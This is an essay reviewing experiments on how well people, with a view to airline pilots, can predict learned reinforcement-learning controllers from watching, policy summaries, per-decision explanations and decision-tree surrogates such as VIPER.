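*The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) tested whether people are better at noticing that a system has changed when they control it themselves than when they watch an autopilot control it. Five students in basic flight training used a hand stick to keep a cursor on a moving target. In other trials, they watched an autopilot do it. At random moments in both kinds of trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded to control inputs. Normally the inputs mostly set the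 cursor's speed, but after the change they mostly set its acceleration, which is much harder to control. The students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change.

Students responded faster when they were in control. But when they had no other task, they caught only about 48 per cent of the changes while controlling, compared with 69 per cent while watching. Each student did both jobs and could use what they had learned by controlling when they watched, so the experiment could not separate the two kinds of learning.

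Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore repeated the first experiment with separate groups. Eighteen students took part over six days. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three, a second group did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout. This time the people in control were both faster and more accurate than the monitors, and the gap on a combined score was about five times as large as before.

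The main finding is that students who began by controlling were later better monitors than students who had only just begun monitoring. Three days of monitoring did not make the third group better at monitoring in the second half, and it gave the second group little help when they began controlling. The second group had a small advantage on the first day of testing, but it was not statistically reliable and had gone by the next day.

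Kessel and Wickens attributed the advantage of steering to what people feel through the hand. A person who is steering starts to compensate for a change and can feel that compensation before the error on the screen has grown large. A later test did not support this explanation. Gawron (2019) reports in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on how people detect failures, that Kessel and Wickens expected detection to get worse without resistance in the stick, but it did not.

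Gawron also reports evidence that points the other way. In a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. They missed some failures on axes they were flying by hand, but none on axes the autopilot was flying. Landing an aircraft takes far more attention than following a dot, and the failures were also different. Wickens and Kessel describe similar work by Ephrath in which the failures pushed the aircraft off its path instead of changing how it handled, so pilots had less to feel through the controls. Both sets of results fit Rouse's 1981 suggestion that controlling helps when it provides cues to the failure and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise just adds work.

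These experiments are indirect evidence about supervising a learned controller, because they measure whether people notice a change after it has happened, not whether they can predict what the system will do next. The students also learned how the cursor responds to the stick rather than the autopilot's policy. Similarly, a pilot who flies by hand learns what the aircraft can do. This knowledge rules out some forecasts of the controller's behavior, but two controllers can fly the same aircraft very differently. Manual practice should help most when the learned policy resembles the way pilots fly, as it might if the designers trained it on recordings of pilots.

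### Playing with a learned agent

One study used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, though in a word game. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had 89 people guess a secret word from one-word hints that the agent gave. Some played five games and some played ten, and all then answered questions about how the agent worked. Those who had played ten games answered no more accurately than those who had played five.

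People who won more often had more accurate ideas about the agent. The others were more likely to think that it adjusted its hints in response to their wrong guesses, which it rarely did, and that it remembered earlier games, which it never did. Both would be reasonable to expect of a human partner, and people had little chance to learn otherwise in a few games. In a smaller study, 11 people talked aloud as they played, and some found justifications for plainly unhelpful hints.

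Five extra games is not much exposure, and a questionnaire is a weaker test than asking people to predict the next hint. It is also unclear whether a good mental model helped people to win or winning helped them to form one. But the study shows that knowing what goes into a learned system can mislead people about what it will do. The agent had access to a database of general knowledge that included the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, yet its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

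### Choosing what to show

Pilots who watch a controller at work mostly see routine situations, because those occur most often. A policy summary shows them a selection of situations instead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, lists summaries as one of four ways to explain a policy as a whole. The others are to build a policy that people can read, to restate the problem in readable terms, and to provide tools for inspecting the policy visually.

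The best-known method for choosing the situations comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It gives each situation *x* an importance score:

*I*(*x*) = max *Q*(*x*, *a*) − min *Q*(*x*, *a*)

Here *Q*(*x*, *a*) is the estimated total reward if the agent takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest of these estimates across all available actions. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where carrying on instead of turning off means a long detour.

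A collision-avoidance policy might lose 1,000 points for a collision and 1 for each change of course. In an empty sky, carrying on loses nothing and a climb or descent loses 1, so the importance is 1. If another aircraft is ahead and slightly above, the chance of a collision might be 2 per cent after a descent, 40 per cent with no change, and 90 per cent after a climb. The values of descending, carrying on and climbing are then −21, −400 and −901, so the importance is 880.

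To make a summary, a program runs the agent in simulation, scores each situation the agent meets, and keeps short clips of the highest-scoring ones. Since these may all be nearly identical, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds a situation only if it differs enough from those already chosen. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities better from these summaries than from baseline ones, and better still from those made with the variant.

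In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on neural-network agents. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman. One agent's reward was the game's normal score, another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. They summarized each agent's play with five short clips from a 10,000-step recording. Some of the 133 participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and others saw clips chosen at random. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, described the strategy in words, and said which of two agents they would choose to play on their behalf.

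People who saw chosen clips were significantly better at naming the important objects. They were also better at picking the stronger agent, at least among participants who saw only clips. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced each move, but the choice of clips mattered more than the maps.

A random sample of clips fairly represents ordinary watching, so the result suggests that a pilot would learn more from a few well-chosen encounters than from the same amount of routine flight time. It doesn't show that the pilot could then predict the controller, because Huber and colleagues didn't ask people what an agent would do next. A person can recognise that an agent seeks power pills without knowing which way it will turn at the next junction.

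The importance score is also an imperfect guide to what pilots need to see. It is high wherever one action would be disastrous, even if nobody would expect the controller to take that action. If a crash carries the same penalty as a collision, flying level just above a ridge scores 1,001, because a descent would hit the ground. This is higher than the score for the encounter with the other aircraft, although every pilot could predict that the controller will not descend. A summary meant to improve pilots' forecasts would instead pick situations in which those forecasts are wrong, and finding them requires asking pilots for forecasts first.

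The score also relies on the agent's own estimates of reward. If a trained network wrongly estimates that all its actions are safe in some rare encounter, the importance of that encounter is close to zero and the summary leaves it out. Pilots can therefore be least likely to see the situations that the controller misjudges most.

An air traffic controller may have to anticipate several learned policies at once. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the behaviour of robot teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Because the robots act independently, the order in which two tasks will be finished is often not fixed. For each simulated run, their program draws a diagram showing which robots did each task, with an arrow between two tasks only where one had to come before the other.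 Users see simplified versions of the diagrams for the three most frequent plans in 100 runs, each consisting of a table of which robots do each task and a list of ordering rules.

Twenty people used these summaries and more conventional ones, in which each robot had its own flowchart, to answer questions such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. They rated the new summaries slightly more complete but not easier to understand, so ratings again did not match performance.

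The test was small, and it mainly measured how well people could read a summary, rather than how well the summary covers what the robots will do. In the largest search-and-rescue problem, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so three plans would have covered 3 per cent of them. Readers also cannot conclude from three plans that one task must always come before another, because the summary may omit a run in which the order differs.

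### Rare situations and retraining

A short test can miss rare situations, and longer exposure only partly solves the problem. If a controller does something unexpected in one out of every 100 level-offs, a pilot who watches 300 level-offs has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no surprises (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the surprises occur once in every 1,000 level-offs, the pilot would have to watch about 3,000 to reduce the chance of seeing none to 5 per cent.

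This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the 300 cases are a random sample of future cases. If they all come from calm weather and light traffic, they give almost no information about storms, where the pilot would probably fall back on straight-line extrapolation. Long exposure can also make people less watchful. Gawron describes research by Parasuraman and others in which people detected fewer failures of an automated system when it was more reliable.

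Retraining causes a different problem, because new weights can change what the controller does in any situation. None of these experiments tested how people cope with such changes. Popowski and colleagues kept each algorithm fixed, but note that users of real platforms often have to adjust to changes in the algorithm.

Suppose that engineers retrain the three-unit altitude network and the only change is the climb rate above which the brake acts. That threshold used to be 1,500 feet per minute plus twice the remaining distance in feet, and it is now 1,200 plus twice the distance. In an ordinary level-off, the climb rate is about four times the remaining distance and never much above 2,000, so neither version brakes. A pilot could watch a thousand ordinary level-offs after the update and see no difference. But with 200 feet to go and a climb rate of 3,000 feet per minute, the old version commands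 a descent at 300 feet per minute and the new one commands a descent at 600.

Separate summaries of the old and new versions might not reveal this either, because two good policies tend to have the same important situations and act alike in most of them. *I Don't Think So* proposes building summaries from the situations in which two agents disagree. For an update, such a summary would skip the ordinary level-offs and show the pilot the fast approach, if the simulation included one.

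## Experiments in which people receive explanations of single decisions

A pilot who only watches a controller has to guess why it acts as it does. Designers can add a display that explains each decision. Each explanation covers one situation and the action the controller took, but the pilot needs to predict the next action in a situation that hasn't been explained. Experiments on these displays therefore test whether people can apply what they learn from one decision to another.

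### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward bars, on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a longer account. In their strategy game, a trained agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and has to attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its friends suffer damage. At each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did, along with any explanation. One group saw saliency maps, another reward bars, a third both, and a control group neither.

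Reward bars split up the agent's estimate of future reward, *Q*(*x*, *a*). This agent had six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort, and a separate small network estimated each one:

*Q*(*x*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*x*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*x*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*x*, *a*)

The display drew a bar for each term, or 24 bars for the four possible actions. The earlier collision-avoidance example would need only two bars per action, one for the risk of collision and one for the change of course. Descending was worth −21, which splits into −20 and −1. Carrying on splits into −400 and 0, and climbing into −900 and −1. A pilot could see at a glance that the collision risk determines the choice.

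A program draws a saliency map by changing one property of one object, for example turning an enemy into a friend or altering its health by 30 per cent, and recalculating *Q*. The more the estimate changes, the brighter the object appears on the map. The tutorial compared this to "where the eyeballs of the AI fall", although the agent has no gaze and the map measures how sensitive *Q* is to these changes.

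At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against the agent's main principles, such as attacking enemies rather than friends. People who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither display alone produced a significant improvement, but each seemed to help people notice different things. The agent had hit friends at random during training, and its estimates still included penalties for doing so even though it had stopped. All eight people who noticed this had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps.

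The displays also took effort to use. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. Those who saw both felt more time pressure than expected from each display's separate effect.

None of the displays reliably improved predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. When there was only one enemy to attack, nearly everyone predicted correctly. On two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On three other decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best. In one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both displays tried to combine the agent's own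 health, the other objects' health and whether each was a friend, and chose the wrong quadrant.

Reward bars did give people a clue about one of the agent's odd habits. The agent ignored enemy tanks if it could attack any other enemy, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. None of its six reward types was for damaging a tank, so there was never a bar for tanks. Only 19 people correctly predicted the hardest of these decisions. About two-thirds of them had seen reward bars, but they made up only about one in five of all the people who saw the bars.

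The reasons people gave suggest that a display can draw attention away from the situation, much as a pilot might study the explanation instead of the traffic. Many of those who saw reward bars tried to predict how the next bars would look and chose the action from that. People who saw only the bars mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than any other group.

An accurate explanation can also strengthen an operator's belief in a wrong rule. Suppose a saliency map accompanies the three-unit altitude network described earlier. In an ordinary level-off, with 200 feet to go and a climb rate of 800 feet per minute, raising the distance by 10 per cent raises the command by 80 feet per minute, while raising the climb rate by 10 per cent changes nothing. The map would correctly show that only distance matters here, which would seem to confirm a pilot's belief that the command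 is always four times the distance. At the same distance but a climb rate of 3,000 feet per minute, a 10 per cent change in climb rate changes the command by 300 feet per minute, and a 10 per cent change in distance changes it by only 120. The map would then correctly highlight the climb rate, but only after the controller had surprised the pilot.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

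Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, found a similar difference between describing an agent and predicting it. Their 69 participants, who had no background in AI, watched two neural-network agents play noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, with four in a row to win. The agent scored each square by subtracting its estimated chance of losing from its estimated chance of winning. Participants predicted 17 of one agent's moves over three games.

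Of these participants, 34 saw the original display, which had three charts of the agent's scores. The other 35 saw a version that a team of AI practitioners had redesigned for people the original served poorly, such as those who like to gather plenty of information before acting. Participants most often mentioned two of the changes, the exact percentages that appeared when they pointed at a square's score and a list of the agent's five highest-rated squares at its last move.

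The average score for understanding the agent's behaviour was 129 with the new display and 109 with the old one, but the average prediction error was also higher, at 0.126 compared with 0.113. This error was measured by comparing the agent's scores for the predicted square and the chosen one. The evidence for both differences is weak. The improvement in understanding just reached significance (p = 0.049) in a one-tailed test, which assumes that the redesign could only help. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.098, similar to the 0.089 for the increase in prediction error. The understanding score also counted every mention of a correct idea, which favours people who wrote more.

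Even so, both effects could be real. The understanding score rewarded true general statements, such as "the agent picks squares with high scores", and the new display made this one easy to notice. But to predict a move from it, a person needs the agent's scores for the current position, which appeared only after the move.

Participants did have the list from the previous move, and those with the new display chose squares from it significantly more often. This worked when the position had changed little. In one case, the opponent's move changed the position so much that the agent's next choice, square F3, was not on the list. With the old display, 20 of 34 people predicted F3, compared with 8 of 35 with the new one. A cockpit display of the advisories that a system has just considered could mislead pilots in the same way if the other aircraft turned.

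Hamid and colleagues suggest that education research may help explain the gap. People can know facts about a procedure without being able to carry it out, and they usually need practice before they can. Hamid and colleagues also argue that people need to predict only some of a system's decisions. For example, someone buying a self-driving car may need to know whether it will brake for a pedestrian, but not which route it will take. Most of the decisions a pilot needs to anticipate are more like braking than choosing a route.

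### Explanations that improved predictions

In several experiments, explanations did help people predict a system's actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) explains an agent's choices with a graph showing which actions affect which quantities, and which quantities lead to reward. The agent played StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. If someone asks why it is training soldiers, the answer is that this gives it more units, which it needs to destroy enemy units and buildings. In an online experiment, 120 people predicted the agent's actions by choosing from a short list. The causal explanations led to better predictions than an earlier type of explanation based only on states and actions.

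*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this method. For this paper, 30 people first gave 240 explanations of agents' behaviour, often mentioning a later action that the current one would make possible. A distal explanation therefore includes that later action, which a separate network predicts, and a threshold from a decision tree that imitates the agent. For example, the agent trains soldiers because it has fewer than the best number, 18, and training them will enable an attack.

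The experiment had 90 crowd workers and three scenarios, all built with StarCraft II. Each person had no explanation in one scenario, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. They watched clips, asked "why" and "why not" questions if they had an explanation, and then answered questions about four new clips. Each question offered three actions and "I don't know". The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

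| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Building together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios. Causal explanations were significantly better than none only in the first, and that result fell just short of significance (p = 0.056) in a test based on each person's total score. The largest gain, in the building scenario, is the least relevant to anticipation because participants were asked what they themselves would do next to help the agent, and they could answer well without predicting the agent's action. The increases in the other two scenarios, from 38 to 60 per cent and from 62 to 80 per cent, are better evidence.

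Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained extra models alongside an agent. Each model learned how strongly one source of reward affected the agent. A program then used these models to compare the path the agent took with the one a person expected. A typical explanation is that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles, so going up "feels safer".

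In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes on the map were dangerous, but participants did not know which ones. In the first round, the program chose the dangerous shapes after each person had answered, so that everyone got it wrong. The next two rounds kept the same dangerous shapes and tested what people had learned. The share who got both of these rounds right was 86 per cent with experiential explanations, 67 per cent with the agent's average *Q* values for the two paths, 63 per cent with a heatmap of *Q* values, and 55 per cent with only the correct answer. Guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time. With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between experiential explanations and the correct answer alone was statistically significant.

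These explanations probably worked because they gave people a fact they could use again. Someone who knows that blue shapes are dangerous, or that the threshold is 18 soldiers, can easily predict the agent's next choice. A set of 24 bars describes only one moment, so the viewer has to work out what will still hold at the next. The tasks were also easier than the tank game in one respect, because participants chose between only two or three actions, and in the up-or-down task a single fact settled the answer. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also built explanations for a more complicated game with 15 kinds of influence, but they didn't test those on people and checked only whether the extra models agreed with the agent's own estimates.

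Other explanations show a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. These should help with prediction because they show roughly where the agent switches from one action to another. A pilot might learn that the system would have advised a climb if the other aircraft had been 200 feet lower. The evidence is mixed. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), altered images of this kind helped people to recognise agents' strategies, but not to choose the right agent for a task. In *RACCER* (2023), people studied ten explained situations and then predicted the agent's action in ten more without explanations. They did better with examples designed specifically for reinforcement learning than with those from *GANterfactual-RL*. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead generates an earlier situation that would have led the agent to do what the user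 expected. This made people better at identifying what in the environment had caused a failure, which is useful after an incident but is different from predicting what the agent will do.

### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now give the explanations to a language model and ask it to make the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined whether this is a fair test of an explanation. They had four language models predict the answers of text classifiers that, for example, sorted biographies by profession or film reviews by opinion. The models made these predictions with and without several kinds of explanation.

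On several datasets, the language models matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time without any explanation, using only a description of the task and the names of the categories. The classifier was, by design, wrong on half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true category would match it 50 per cent of the time. One that scored 70 per cent must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added only a little for three of the four models, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. Poché and colleagues think the models mostly solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation, though they note that their results don't prove this.

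Hiding the category names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", stops a language model from answering from general knowledge, but it created another problem. An "explanation" that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon" scored higher than every real explanation of the same type, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier works.

The human experiments described above don't depend on this method, but researchers studying flight controllers could be tempted to use it because trained pilots are harder to recruit than students. A language model trained on a lot of text about collision avoidance might predict most advisories correctly with any explanation or none, in which case its score would be weak evidence of whether the explanation would help a pilot. The models in this test had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. The much stronger models available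 in late 2026 might make better use of explanations, or might need them even less.

Pilots also bring prior knowledge, so experiments with them need similar precautions. A group that receives no explanation shows how well people can predict from general knowledge alone, and most of the experiments above had one. Poché and colleagues also recommend testing more cases in which the classifier is wrong, because these show what is peculiar to it. For a flight controller, the equivalent would be situations in which it does something most pilots would not.

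### From games to the cockpit

None of these experiments tested pilots. The participants were mostly students or crowd workers, they learned about an agent in two hours or less, and a wrong prediction had no effect on what happened next. Pilots train for longer, know their field and have more reason to predict correctly.

Anderson and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether background matters, though the backgrounds they studied are very different from an airline pilot's. About three-quarters of their participants had played at least ten hours of strategy games, and half were studying engineering. Among people who saw no explanation or only saliency maps, those with such backgrounds described the agent better. But background had little or no consistent relationship with how well people predicted the agent's actions.

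The failures in these experiments are more likely to carry over to pilots than the successes. Participants in the tank game had eight minutes for most decisions, and those with both displays still felt rushed, while a pilot responding to a collision warning has only seconds. The successes came from telling newcomers something they didn't know, such as which obstacles an agent avoided, and a pilot may already know the equivalent. To help pilots, explanations would then need to provide facts about the controller that are new to them and hold in many situations.

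An explanation also has to teach a pilot more than the same time spent watching would. The experiment in *CausalXRL* (2026) is designed to test this. Participants predict which of eight plans an agent will follow in a strategy game. One group can look back at earlier states of the game, and the other gets causal explanations instead. A similar comparison would suit pilot training, where a crew can replay an encounter on the ground and spend eight minutes on a single decision.

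## Decision trees and rules as simplified descriptions of a neural policy

After an explanation of one decision, the pilot still has to work out what will hold in the next situation. A surrogate describes the whole policy in a form simple enough to read. It is usually a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the situation. In a tree for a collision-avoidance network, the first question might be whether the other aircraft is less than 35 seconds away. If it isn't, the tree predicts no advisory. If it is, the next question might be whether that aircraft is higher. Each path ends at a leaf, which specifies an action.

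A pilot who learns such a tree uses it as a mental model of the network and so repeats the tree's errors. The tree's fidelity, the share of situations in which it gives the same action as the network, therefore roughly limits how well the pilot can predict the network.

### Fitting a tree to a network

The simplest method is to run the network in simulation, record each situation and the action the network takes, and fit a tree to the records. Such a tree often performs badly when used as the controller, because a small mistake can lead to a situation that the network never reached and the records don't cover, where the tree makes more mistakes. An algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") addresses this by running the tree as the controller and recording the situations it reaches. It adds these to the records, along with the action the network would have taken in each, and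 fits a new tree.

The extra data make a large difference. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) compares the two methods on balancing a pole on a cart, where a neural network got the maximum score of 1,000. A tree based only on the network's own runs scored 155 with 256 leaves, while a tree made with DAgger scored 777 with 32 leaves. The extra data should also help a tree that is used only to describe the network, because a pilot may engage the controller in a situation it would not have reached by itself.

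DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a version called VIPER that concentrates on situations where a mistake could be expensive. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network in simulation for a number of episodes and record every situation. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead.
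2. Label each situation with the action the network would take.
3. Add the labelled situations to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this collection, choosing each situation *x* with a probability proportional to *w*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) − min *Q*(*x*, *a*). Here *V*(*x*) is the total reward the network expects if it follows its own policy, and min *Q*(*x*, *a*) is what it expects after the worst available action.
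5. Fit a tree to this training set.
6. Repeat from step 1, and at the end keep the tree that performs best in validation.

If the network always takes the action it rates highest, *w*(*x*) equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In the earlier collision example, VIPER would be 880 times as likely to draw the encounter as the empty sky. High weights on obvious cases, such as flying level just above a ridge, are useful for training a tree, which has to get those right too. But VIPER, like HIGHLIGHTS, gives little weight to rare encounters that the network wrongly rates as safe, so the tree may describe those badly.

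Weighting produces much smaller trees. Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER on the video game Pong for 80 rounds of ten episodes each, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), compared with 7,967 for DAgger. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which argues for optimising a tree directly, even VIPER's trees are larger than they need to be for their performance.

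### Agreement at one step and over a whole flight

A tree with 95 per cent fidelity is still likely to differ from the network at some point in a flight, because a flight has many steps. If the tree's errors are independent, the chance that it matches the network on all of 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a fidelity of about 99.95 per cent.

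A tree's errors cluster in time because an aircraft's situation changes little from one second to the next. If the tree is wrong now, it will probably still be wrong a second later. Errors are also more common in rare situations, where the tree had few examples to learn from, and near the points where the network switches from one action to another.

Suppose that fidelity is still 95 per cent, but errors come in runs of 20 steps on average. The tree then matches the network throughout about 73 per cent of 100-step flights, and these go exactly as the pilot expects. In the other 27 per cent, the tree is wrong for an average of about 19 steps, so the pilot may be wrong for a whole manoeuvre. If the errors were independent, fidelity would be the same, but almost every flight would contain a few isolated wrong steps, which a pilot might hardly notice.

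Fidelity also does not measure how much reward each error loses. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor where the best policy is to walk left, then turn down at one spot to collect a reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy only at that spot but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another reward nearly as large.

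This also happens with real surrogates. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained networks with three reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) on two Atari games and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They fitted several kinds of surrogate to each network, including decision trees and logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. The table gives each surrogate's score when it played the game itself, as a percentage of the network's score.

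| Game | Training algorithm | Tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 |

In the last row, the tree agreed with the network in 78 per cent of situations and logistic regression did so in 73 per cent, so the tree described the network better even though it flew much worse. Because of such cases, Qian and colleagues treat the score as their main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a replacement for the network. For someone who has to predict the network, fidelity should come first, because a surrogate that lands twice as well as the network behaves differently from it.

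The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games, where the network chose the same action in every recorded situation. A tree with a single leaf reproduces that policy perfectly, so 100 per cent fidelity means little unless the policy varies.

### Steps and slopes

Decision trees work well for policies that choose from a short list of actions, but poorly for policies whose output varies smoothly, because an ordinary leaf holds one fixed value.

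A controller that brings an aircraft back to its planned track might command half a degree of bank for every degree of heading error, plus five degrees for every mile off track. Heading errors range from −25 to 25 degrees and distances from −2.5 to 2.5 miles, so each input can move the command by up to 25 degrees. A tree has to stay within one degree of the command, so the command can vary by no more than two degrees within a leaf.

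If only the heading error varied, 13 leaves would be enough. With both inputs, the tree needs 625, because the two degrees within each leaf now have to cover changes in both. A third input with an equally large effect would raise the number to more than 52,000. Yet one equation describes the whole policy: bank equals half the heading error plus five times the distance. The tree also predicts that the bank will hold steady and then jump, as if the controller had modes, but the actual command changes gradually.

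Bastani and colleagues ran into this problem with half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Their tree scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes. A compromise is to replace the fixed value at each leaf with a linear rule, such as the one for bank. On a version of the pole-balancing task, they fitted a tree with one question and two linear rules to a conventional optimal controller, and the tree got a perfect score.

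*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* measures how much the linear rules help. Its trees are trained directly by reinforcement learning, and no network is involved in the finished controller. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, the results were:

| Controller | Leaves | Inputs in each leaf's rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with fixed values | 32 | 0 | 192 |
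| Tree with linear rules | 8 | 2 | 258 |
| Tree with linear rules | 8 | 3 | 276 |
| Tree with linear rules | 8 | 8 | 301 |
| Neural network with 68,610 parameters | – | – | 299 |

Eight linear rules matched the network, but each used all eight inputs. A pilot can't evaluate a sum of eight terms in flight but might manage one or two, and even a rough reading of such a rule ("more bank the further off track") would help. Restricting each rule to two inputs lowered the score by about 14 per cent.

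Linear rules work only if the output is a quantity. Qian and colleagues also tried fitting a single linear formula to the number of the chosen action and rounding the result. On Road Runner, which has 18 actions, its score fell to almost zero. The numbers only label the actions, so action 7 is not halfway between actions 6 and 8 in any useful sense.

### How large a tree people can use

Researchers have often assumed that people can read decision trees. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that some work promoting tree policies as more interpretable included no experiments with people.

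How easy a decision tree is to use depends on what the person has to do. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes working out one action from reading the entire policy. The 769-node Pong tree contains 384 questions, but if it were perfectly balanced, finding one action would require answering at most nine of them. That might be feasible on the ground, but a pilot in the air also wants to know what the controller will do if the other aircraft turns, which means following several paths through the tree.

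Kohler and colleagues avoid the cost of human studies by rewriting every policy as a plain step-by-step program and measuring how long the program takes to run and how much storage it uses. The results broadly agree with earlier user studies, but they can't show how many questions a person can answer correctly.

In a study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people worked out what a pole-balancing policy would do in five situations. They used a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic easier. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

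*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a larger study, in which 231 people recruited online predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or one of two kinds of written description. People given trees answered an average of 1.1 to 1.3 more questions correctly than those given text, yet they preferred to use the text. Among people with little computing experience, however, one of the written descriptions led to about two more correct answers than the tree. Pilots are used to following checklists, which may help them with trees, but a designer should test this before relying on it.

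In the human study by Qian and colleagues, 50 participants saw situations from Ms. Pacman alongside a decision tree and worked out the tree's action in four of them. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, not the network, so even a perfect score would show only that people can follow the tree. The printed trees also stop after three levels of questions, whereas the fidelity and game scores come from the full trees. The questions themselves mean little to a reader. The first question in one tree is whether "feature 13" is at most 0.81, and feature 13 is a number that a neural network extracted from the screen. A cockpit tree could use altitude and closing speed instead, as the Lunar Lander trees use descent rate and angle.

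In all these studies, people could look at the tree while they answered. No study varied the size of the tree to find where accuracy drops, or had people learn a tree and then predict from memory, as a pilot would usually have to.

### Explanations written from a tree

A program can also use the tree to write explanations without showing the tree itself. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a tree to an agent's policy with DAgger, extracted the path through the tree for the current situation, and gave that path to a language model to explain in ordinary English.

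The researchers' main test was a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. One path through the engineer's decision tree has 32 conditions, nearly all about which rooms contain rubble or where the two agents are. A person explained this path by saying that the engineer is heading for a room with rubble and seems to be looking mainly for rubble to clear. The researchers gave the language model this explanation as an example.

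In the experiment, 29 people watched an agent and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 to 18 times as high with explanations that the language model wrote from the tree as with no explanation, a plain-text list of the tree's conditions, or explanations that the model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour. All three differences were statistically significant. Although the plain list came from the same route through the tree as the model's explanation, people gained little from it and much more from the model's summary of what the conditions had in common.

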